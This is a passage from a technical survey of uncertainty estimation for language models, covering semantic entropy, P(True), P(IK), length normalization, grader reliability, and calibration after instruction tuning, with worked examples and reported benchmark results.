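where the generic prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0002. The scores are 100 and 20, so the bath wins. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSWAG it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The score can also exceed one, so it helps to choose an answer but does not give a probability that the answer is right.

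Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition was the cause by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The model scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", rather than "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The scored string is then the same for every option, so the options no longer compete. In one case, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less likely, but left the reversed score at about −12.

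The evidence is weaker over the whole dataset. Reversing the questions improved the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight model sizes, made no difference for one, and lowered it for three, including the two largest. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that all their scoring methods perform equally well on the reversed questions, but this was inevitable because the methods differ only in how they treat different answer strings.

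Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm the competition can do. It cannot change the model's choice if

1 − (total probability of the options) < p(top option) − p(second option).

If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if they all meant "puddle", that option would only reach 0.45. When the prompt included the options and two solved examples, competition between strings with the same meaning could have affected at most 5% of the choices of models trained to follow instructions. For some models without this training, showing the options raised the options' total probability but lowered accuracy, so the probability missing from the options was not the main reason for these models' mistakes.

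A developer can largely remove the competition in multiple choice by showing the model the list. For a free-form answer there is no list to show. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that, asked for the capital of France, assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three strings is

−(0.5 · log 0.5 + 0.4 · log 0.4 + 0.1 · log 0.1) = 0.943 nats.

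Two of the strings have the same meaning, so the model gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, and the entropy over meanings is only 0.325 nats. (The paper's values, 0.31 for strings and 0.16 for meanings, are the entropy sums divided by the number of terms.) About two thirds of the apparent uncertainty is about wording. MaxProb has the same problem because it gives 0.5 for an answer whose meaning has a probability of 0.9.

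### Length

If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.81 and a twelve-token answer has 0.28. With a threshold of 0.5, a system would return "It's Paris" but withhold a twelve-token sentence with the same content. Length normalization, which Malinin and Gales used with ensembles, gives both answers a score of 0.9.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalization as an assumption that uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer. This is reasonable when length is a matter of style, but less so when a longer answer makes more claims that could be wrong, or when the right answer is normally short and a long one suggests an error. In their experiments, normalization had a large effect on CoQA, whose reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where most are single words or short phrases.

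Holtzman and colleagues suggest another reason why dividing by length can help. Language models split text into tokens that are about equally common, so the number of tokens in a phrase roughly indicates how rare it is in general. Dividing by length would then have part of the same effect as dividing by the phrase's probability after a generic prompt.

### Strings that nobody can list

As in translation, a program can only sample some of the strings a model might write. If an answer has a probability of 0.1, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues note that rare strings matter a great deal for entropy because the logarithms of their probabilities are large and negative.

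Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, compare the number of samples that guarantee a good estimate of the entropy with the number needed to estimate the log-probability of the single most likely string. For samples drawn directly from the model, their bounds are

entropy: N ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) · log(2/δ)

most likely string: N ≥ (1 / P) · log(1/δ).

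Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and P is the combined probability of all strings whose log-probability is within ε of the highest. If log-probabilities range from −20 to 0, ε is 0.5 and δ is 5%, the entropy bound requires about 2,950 samples. With the same ε and δ, if P is 30%, ten samples are enough to estimate the most likely string.

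The entropy bound covers the worst case, so a much smaller sample is often enough. The other bound requires many samples when no string has much probability, which is common for long outputs, as Ott and colleagues found in translation.

### Deciding what counts as right

In a classification test, a program compares the chosen label with the correct one. For free-form answers, Kuhn and colleagues used Rouge-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, even if the words are not adjacent. They counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3.

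This rule can mark a correct answer wrong when it is written as a full sentence. In its usual form, Rouge-L combines precision and recall in the same way as F1. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of its six words matches, so the precision is 1/6, the recall is 1 and the score is 0.29, which counts as wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that the rule agreed with human judgment 96% of the time on TriviaQA, where the model mostly gave short answers, and 89% on CoQA. The choice of rule also changes the measured accuracy, which for their largest model on TriviaQA was 50.6% by this rule and 39.4% by exact match.

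Calibration is even harder to measure, because correctness depends on what an answer means, while the model's probability is for one string. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's own probabilities, a researcher would need the total probability of every correct phrasing. If a model always divides its probability as in the Paris example, and its preferred meaning is right 90% of the time, its probabilities for meanings are perfectly calibrated. However, its confidence in its top string is 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0.4. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues report AUROC, which requires only a ranking and a grade for each answer. ECE remains usable for scores that are not the probability of one phrasing, such as P(True), although it still depends on the grades.

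### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings in the Paris example, estimated from samples. Kuhn and colleagues draw about ten answers to the same question from one model. A smaller language model called DeBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The program attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only when read as an answer to the question.

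Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the program rarely has to check them all. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the totals:

SE = −Σ P(c) · log P(c), with the sum running over the groups c.

Kuhn and two of the same colleagues later added a simpler version that replaces the probabilities with counts. If a model answers "1879" five times, "in 1879" three times and "1897" twice, the entropy over strings is 1.03. Grouping the first two answers gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and a semantic entropy of 0.50. This version also works with commercial models that return only text.

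Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of language models from Meta, using about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. On CoQA the model could read a passage, and on TriviaQA it had to answer from memory. The AUROC for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, was:

| Confidence score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalized entropy over strings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
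| Number of different meanings in ten answers | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The advantage over string entropy was small. It persisted when the grading rule changed, although on CoQA it nearly disappeared under exact match (0.675 against 0.673). Counting the different meanings worked almost as well on TriviaQA, where the model gave an average of 3.9 meanings when wrong and 1.9 when right.

How well semantic entropy works also depends on the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate, and an intermediate setting of 0.5 worked best. At 1.5, many of the answers on CoQA were nonsense. DeBERTa then judged only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures, and length-normalized entropy did better than semantic entropy.

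### The revised method and its results

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised the method and tested it on newer models. They aimed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. An answer is arbitrary if another sample may give a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answer KRAS G12D.

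Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered questions from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google queries and arithmetic problems. They answered in full sentences, without access to any passage. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for length-normalized string entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal values. The classifier did even worse when trained on questions from a different dataset than the test questions, much like the calibrators for passage readers.

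The advantage over string entropy had grown from about 0.03 or less to 0.10. Full sentences can vary in wording far more than short phrases, so this growth would be expected if string entropy does worse mostly because it counts paraphrases as different answers. But the two papers differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group behind both papers, lists the changes. The second paper used language models instead of word overlap to grade the answers and fixed programming errors that had made the earlier results much worse than they should have been.

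The formula changed too. The 2023 paper estimates semantic entropy as

−(1/|C|) · Σ log p(c),

where |C| is the number of groups. The 2024 paper first scales the group probabilities so that they add up to one, and then weights each logarithm by its probability, as in the definition of entropy. OATML reports that this worked much better, although the two formulas should have the same expected value.

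That equality would hold for an average over samples, in which a common meaning appears many times. The 2023 formula averages over groups, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. If Paris has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, the formula gives 1.20, while an even split between the two gives 0.69, so it ranks the nearly certain case as more uncertain. The 2024 formula gives 0.33 and 0.69. The scaling is necessary because length-normalized probabilities can add up to more than one. Three answers at 0.9 per token add up to 2.7.

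Farquhar and colleagues also extended the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. Resampling whole sentences would not have worked, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. A language model therefore wrote six questions that each claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This score identified false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

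### Errors that sampling and grouping cannot fix

A model that has learned a falsehood repeats it in every sample, so its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to detect such errors, but their AUROC figures still include them because the test counts every wrong answer. The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement can be misleading too.

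The method still relies on classification, because another model has to decide which answers match. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of DeBERTa's decisions by hand on each dataset and found that about 93% were right on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. In one error that OATML describes, the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" when the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames. The opposite error separated answers that should have counted as the same. In the examples that Farquhar and colleagues print, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Separating the year from the full date gives an entropy of 0.64 instead of zero.

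*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment model with a measure of distance. It represents each answer as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and groups nearby points. Someone still has to choose how far apart two answers can be before they count as different.

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, published in 2025, avoids all-or-nothing groups. It uses decision theory, which judges a choice by its expected usefulness, and defines an answer's usefulness as its similarity to a hypothetical true answer. A simple way to apply this is to average an answer's similarity to the model's other samples, as Kumar and Sarawagi did with BLEU for translation. If a user only needs the year of the BSkyB launch, the similarity between the year and the full date might be 0.9, so the full date has an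 expected similarity of (1 + 1 + 0.9)/3, or 0.97. If the user needs the exact day and a bare year is useless, the full date's expected similarity is 0.67.

This also gives calibration a practical definition, since a researcher can compare the expected similarity with the similarity to the reference answer, without adding up the probability of every correct phrasing. However, someone has to choose a similarity measure that suits the task.

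### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy treats different meanings as rival answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) argues that this is valid only for questions that strongly restrict what a plausible answer can mean. Suppose someone asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, and a model assigns a probability of 0.45 each to acetaminophen and ibuprofen and 0.1 to something useless. The semantic entropy is 0.95, almost three times the 0.33 of the Paris example, although the chance of a bad answer is 10% in both cases.

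Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a test set called MACE to measure this effect. Its 12,000 questions cover six subject areas and are split equally among those with one, two, four and six right answers. Most come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, so widening the range of years allows more right answers without otherwise changing the wording.

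As the number of right answers to a question rose from one to six, the accuracy of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its confidence fell by nearly every measure. In the table, "agreement" is confidence based on how often sampled answers match, and the last column mixes all four kinds of question.

| Confidence score | Average confidence, one right answer | Average confidence, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, mixed questions |
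|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 60.8% | 45.2% | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 77.6% | 71.0% | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Sum of sampled probabilities | – | – | 0.805 | 0.767 |

Confidence based on agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model can produce more of the right answers and therefore switches between them more often.

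Their remedy, in the last row, adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers. The total is high for the headache question because each drug is a likely answer. A model that is guessing tends to produce many different answers with low probabilities, so its total is low. Grouping the answers by meaning turned out to be unnecessary. Scaling the probabilities to add up to one gave every question the same total, so the method did no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.50. Dividing by the total for a candidate list loses the same information.

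The sum cannot distinguish two right answers from one right answer and one equally likely mistake. If a model gives 1879 and 1897 a probability of 0.45 each as Einstein's year of birth, the total is 0.9, but the model is wrong half the time when it answers with one of these years. The result on questions with one right answer suggests that this was not a frequent problem in MACE, but all of MACE's questions follow a few fixed templates, and the questions people ask vary much more.

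### Whether the probability of one answer is enough

On the MACE questions with only one right answer, length-normalized sequence probability did slightly better than semantic entropy, even though it needs no extra samples and does not account for paraphrases. Aichberger and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result and offered a theoretical justification.

Their argument starts from the choice of a scoring rule for predictions. If the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the uncertainty that remains is entropy. If the penalty is instead 0 when the most likely outcome happens and 1 when it does not, the uncertainty is

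1 − P(most likely string).

This is MaxProb applied to whole strings. Finding the most likely string exactly is impossible in practice, so the method approximates it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding can miss a more probable string that begins with a less probable token, but it needs only one run of the model.

They tested six models on TriviaQA, Google queries and arithmetic problems, and compared this probability with five versions of entropy, each based on ten samples. The probability did best in 13 of 18 settings. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models. The semantic entropy results are for the count-based version, which had the highest overall average of the five.

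| Answers and grading | String entropy | Semantic entropy | Greedy sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, graded by word overlap | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Short phrases, graded by a language model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Full sentences, graded by a language model | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Semantic entropy again beat string entropy, so allowing for paraphrases does help methods that rely on sampling. But a single probability did at least as well as semantic entropy. For short phrases, this is probably because there are few ways to word the answer and a single probability avoids the noise of a small sample. On full sentences, where paraphrases should matter most, semantic entropy and the single probability each did best for three of the six models.

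This argument does not remove the wording problem. Aichberger and colleagues mention using the probability of the most likely meaning instead, but this would again require sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, and they leave it to future work.

The figures for full sentences are also hard to reconcile with those of Farquhar and colleagues, who reported an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for semantic entropy in every model family. Aichberger and colleagues followed the same set-up for these answers and used three of the same five datasets, yet none of their entropy scores for full sentences had an AUROC above 0.63. The two studies used different models and different graders, GPT-4 for Farquhar and colleagues and Llama-3.1-70B for Aichberger and colleagues. Between the first two rows of the table, which cover the same kind of short answers and the same confidence scores, changing the grader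 alone lowered every AUROC by about 0.1.

### Graders that change the ranking

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, examined 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% left the grading to a program. Only 23% of those checked the program against human judgment.

People then graded the answers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from TriviaQA and from the ambiguous and unambiguous parts of AmbigQA, which made 12 settings with 100 questions each. Seven confidence scores were ranked by AUROC, using the human grades. Semantic entropy came first in none of the settings. Four kinds of score came first in three settings each: sequence probability (with or without length normalization), P(True), confidence that the model states in words, and semantic confidence, which is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the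 model's answer. String entropy came last in nine settings. With only 100 questions per setting, small differences between the leading methods could easily be chance, but the poor results of string entropy are too consistent for that.

Next, they replaced the human grades with automatic ones. They classed a grader as good if its F1 against the human grades was above 0.7 and as poor if it was below 0.3. The table gives some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is best and 7 is worst:

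| Setting and confidence score | Human grades | Good graders, average | Medium graders, average | Poor graders, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B: semantic confidence | 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B: string entropy | 7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Ambiguous questions, Llama 8B: P(True) | 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B: sequence probability | 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
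| Unambiguous questions, Llama 3B: length-normalized probability | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, poor graders almost reversed the ranking of the scores. Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading errors do the most harm to the most informative scores. Part of this is unavoidable, because any change in rank must move the first score down and the last one up. But random grades would give every score an average rank of about 4, and some of the best scores fell well below that.

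Sequence probability kept its rank even under poor graders. A plausible reason is that answer length biases both graders and confidence scores, a problem Ilia and Aziz cite from earlier work. For example, word overlap marks "The capital of France is Paris" wrong because it is longer than the reference "Paris", and the extra words also lower its probability. The low probability then counts as detecting an error that the model did not make. In the results of Aichberger and colleagues, sequence probability's lead over semantic entropy was also larger with word overlap as the grader (about 0.02) than with a language model (about 0.01).

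The rule that Kuhn and colleagues used, a Rouge-L above 0.3, agreed closely with people on OPT's answers but was only a medium grader for Llama 8B on TriviaQA. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made it a good one. A grader that works for one model may fail for another that writes longer answers. Even graders with nearly the same F1 produced quite different rankings of the confidence scores, because the rankings also depend on whether a grader's mistakes fall on answers with high or low confidence. Ilia and Aziz recommend grading a small sample by hand for every new combination of model and dataset, and checking that the automatic grades rank the confidence scores in the same order as the human grades. Human grades are also imperfect, since two people agreed less often on the ambiguous questions than on TriviaQA, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75 against 0.88.

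## Asking a language model for a yes-or-no or multiple-choice confidence, 2022 to 2026

A free-form answer is not chosen from a fixed set of candidates, but whether it is correct is a yes-or-no question. A language model can therefore write an answer freely and then classify it as true or false. The probability of "true" is not split between different wordings of the answer, and it does not automatically shrink as the answer gets longer. This makes estimating uncertainty a classification problem again, with "true" and "false" as the classes instead of the possible answers.

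Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They first tested whether a large model's probabilities were calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are given to the model.

### Lettered options

The study used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Each prompt contained a question and its options, labeled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the model's probability for each letter served as its confidence in that option. The questions came from BIG Bench (a large collection of language tasks), MMLU (a four-option test covering 57 subjects) and three smaller sets.

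The largest model was well calibrated on most of these questions, even on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, however, Kadavath and colleagues saw no relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

Calibration depended heavily on how the options were presented. When each option has a letter, the model can answer with a single token that has no synonyms, so no probability is lost to other wordings. In BIG Bench's default format, the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice in full, which made calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect good calibration if the model could not see the options, because it would have to divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George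 Washington, the first US president".

A model can also be well calibrated on a list of answers just by comparing them with one another. To test whether models could recognize that no listed answer was right, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not help.

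### P(True) step by step

Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they asked about one answer at a time. In their first test, they took the right option and a random wrong option from each BIG Bench question and asked models separately whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

They then applied the same question to answers that the model had written:

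1. The model writes an answer to the question, sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives the answer as a proposal, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of (A) is the confidence score, P(True).

Later studies usually divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20, P(True) is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

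Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging options written by people. An answer sampled from a model is already plausible to that model, whereas a random wrong option may be easy to reject. Consistent with this, models of every size classified answers written by smaller models more easily.

The five test sets covered trivia, missing words in stories, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short computer programs. Without solved examples specific to the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, for instance, nearly every answer scored above 0.5. Calibration became reasonable when the prompt included 20 examples of answers marked true or false. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall.

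Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. For a question about the third US president, the samples might include "Thomas Jefferson" twice and three other names once each. P(True) can then reflect agreement between the samples without a separate program to group them by meaning. In later comparisons on free-form answers, P(True) sometimes beat semantic entropy and sometimes did worse.

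### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

P(True) needs a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor that needs only the question. They called its output P(IK), for "I know". The predictor is an extra output layer on the language model, and they trained the whole model along with it.

For each question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The loss for that question is

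L = −20 · log p − 10 · log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the share of right answers. P(IK) therefore estimates how often a sampled answer will be right, which is not always the same as knowledge. One of the study's examples is a question asking for any composite number from 1 to 100. Since 74 of the 100 numbers are composite, random guessing would look like knowing the answer about three quarters of the time.

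The next table compares a predictor trained only on TriviaQA with one trained on the first four tasks. It includes the Brier score, the average of (p − c)², where c is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
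|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Neither predictor had trained on the school mathematics problems. The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were much less accurate than those of the predictor trained on arithmetic. On the missing-word questions, it gave nearly every question a low score and did worse than always predicting 0.5. Calibrators for BERT readers had likewise needed examples from more than one kind of data.

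P(IK) did change appropriately with some information absent from its training. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK) and hints taken from other questions lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct hints, but still partly misled the predictor.

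The predictor might have learned only which questions are difficult for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had different training data, and looked at questions that only one model answered correctly. A's predictor averaged 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's predictor averaged 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The differences of 0.055 and 0.068 show that the predictors learned some information specific to their own models, but not much.

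### What instruction tuning does to the letters

Most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested one such model, trained with human preferences, and found it badly overconfident when choosing among lettered options. This training tends to concentrate probability on preferred responses because it rewards them. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence on three test sets.

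In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's Llama models, of up to 70 billion parameters, with their conversational versions on seven datasets. Every conversational version had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model it came from.

They separated the model's uncertainty about the answer from its uncertainty about the format of the response:

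P(letter | question) = P(letter | question, response starts with a letter) · P(response starts with a letter | question).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.24 and the other three letters 0.16 in total, with the remaining 0.60 on openings such as "Let's think step by step". Normalizing over the four letters raises its confidence in A from 0.24 to 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. As with a candidate list, the normalized probability of an answer (0.60) is distinct from the total probability of the listed options (0.40). The original Llama models seemed underconfident when the prompt had no examples because they rarely started with a letter. With five examples, they used the right format and were well calibrated.

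Examples did not have the same effect on the conversational versions, which already tended to start with a letter and remained overconfident. He and colleagues also followed two 7-billion-parameter models through the stages of training. In one, confidence rose throughout. In the other, it stayed the same while the model learned from sample responses, then rose sharply when it learned from human preferences. Neither kind of training taught the models much of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so their confidence grew without a comparable gain in that knowledge.

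Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, find the same pattern in six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy on MMLU from 68.1% to 71.8%, but it also raised the ECE from 6.2% to 19.3%. Putting the question in the usual chat format, which marks who wrote each message, raised the ECE further, to 22.0%.

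These values seem to cover only the chosen option, although the paper describes counting all four. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 42%, as would a model that was almost certain of every answer it chose. If all four options were counted, such a model would have an ECE of about 21%.

### Confidence in an answer with the model's name on it

The chat format also let Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They placed the same answer in either the model's previous message or the user's message and asked how likely it was to be correct. They did this for each of the four options, using P(True), a stated percentage, or a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

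| Version of the model | ECE, P(True) | ECE, percentage | ECE, verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat format | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat format, answer in the model's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat format, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving the answer to the user's message reduced the average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the drop was 8 to 22 points. They call this effect an ownership bias and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence.

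The recommendation is easy to follow, but the test may overstate its benefit. Only one option in four is right, so a constant confidence of 0.25 would produce an ECE of zero. Any change that lowers confidence in every option will therefore improve an overconfident model's calibration. The study compares ECE, Brier scores and average confidence, but not AUROC, so it does not directly show whether the new framing better separates right answers from wrong ones. A model would also normally have chosen only one of the four options, so most of the answers presented as its own were ones it would not have given.

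The closed list made it possible to check whether a model's confidences were consistent. Since exactly one of the four options is right, the confidences should add up to 100%. Their average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The totals can miss 100% because the model is asked about each option separately, without a softmax over the letters to make the probabilities add up.

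### Self-verification against scores that cost nothing

P(True) requires an extra run of the model, so it is worth using only if it improves on scores that are already available. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, makes this comparison with five models on two multiple-choice datasets, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA. The models scored the full text of each option, and the two free scores were the option's sequence probability and its length-normalized version, each normalized over the options. For P(True), each model checked the answer that had the highest length-normalized score. The AUROC was:

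| Model | ARC: length-normalized | ARC: sequence | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: length-normalized | TruthfulQA: sequence | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
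| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

P(True) worked well for Qwen 7B on the science questions. With a maximum error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46% of them using P(True), compared with 33% using sequence probability and 1% using the length-normalized score. On TruthfulQA, sequence probability was better than P(True) for all five models. TinyLlama's P(True) was usually higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

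Phalod suggests that a model may detect that its reasoning was shaky but not that a familiar misconception is false. Phalod also notes that the two datasets differ in too many ways to establish this. Semantic entropy is also poor at detecting falsehoods the model has learned.

Better ranking did not bring better calibration. For Qwen 7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.155 for sequence probability. A higher AUROC also did not always mean better selective prediction. On ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 had a higher AUROC with P(True) but a worse area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.275 compared with 0.233 for sequence probability. This area also depends on how many of the chosen answers are right, and the two scores apply to different answers because sequence probability and its length-normalized version can favor different options.

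The comparison would have been stricter with lettered options, which Kadavath and colleagues had found to give better calibration than full text. Phalod also warns that the results may not extend to open-ended generation, where an answer can be partly right and is harder to grade.

### Monte Carlo dropout on mathematics problems

In mathematics problems, the model writes its reasoning freely, but the final answer is one number that a program can check. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) use such problems to compare P(True) with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 2,019 test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GSMHard (a harder set) and SVAMP (another set of word problems).

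Dropping random units while a model writes a long solution would produce a different solution on every pass. Ma and colleagues therefore let the model write one solution with dropout off, keep that text fixed, and recompute the probabilities of the final answer's tokens several times with dropout on. At each of these tokens, they measure disagreement by the mutual information I, as Malinin and Gales did for ensembles. The confidence is

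c = average over the answer's tokens of (1 − I), with negative values set to 0.

Disagreement settled after about five passes.

The table shows the ECE for three of the models. "Whole solution" is the length-normalized probability of all the tokens, and "final answer" is the same score for the answer's tokens alone.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Whole solution | Final answer | P(True) | Dropout |
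|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.320 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.556 | 0.631 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

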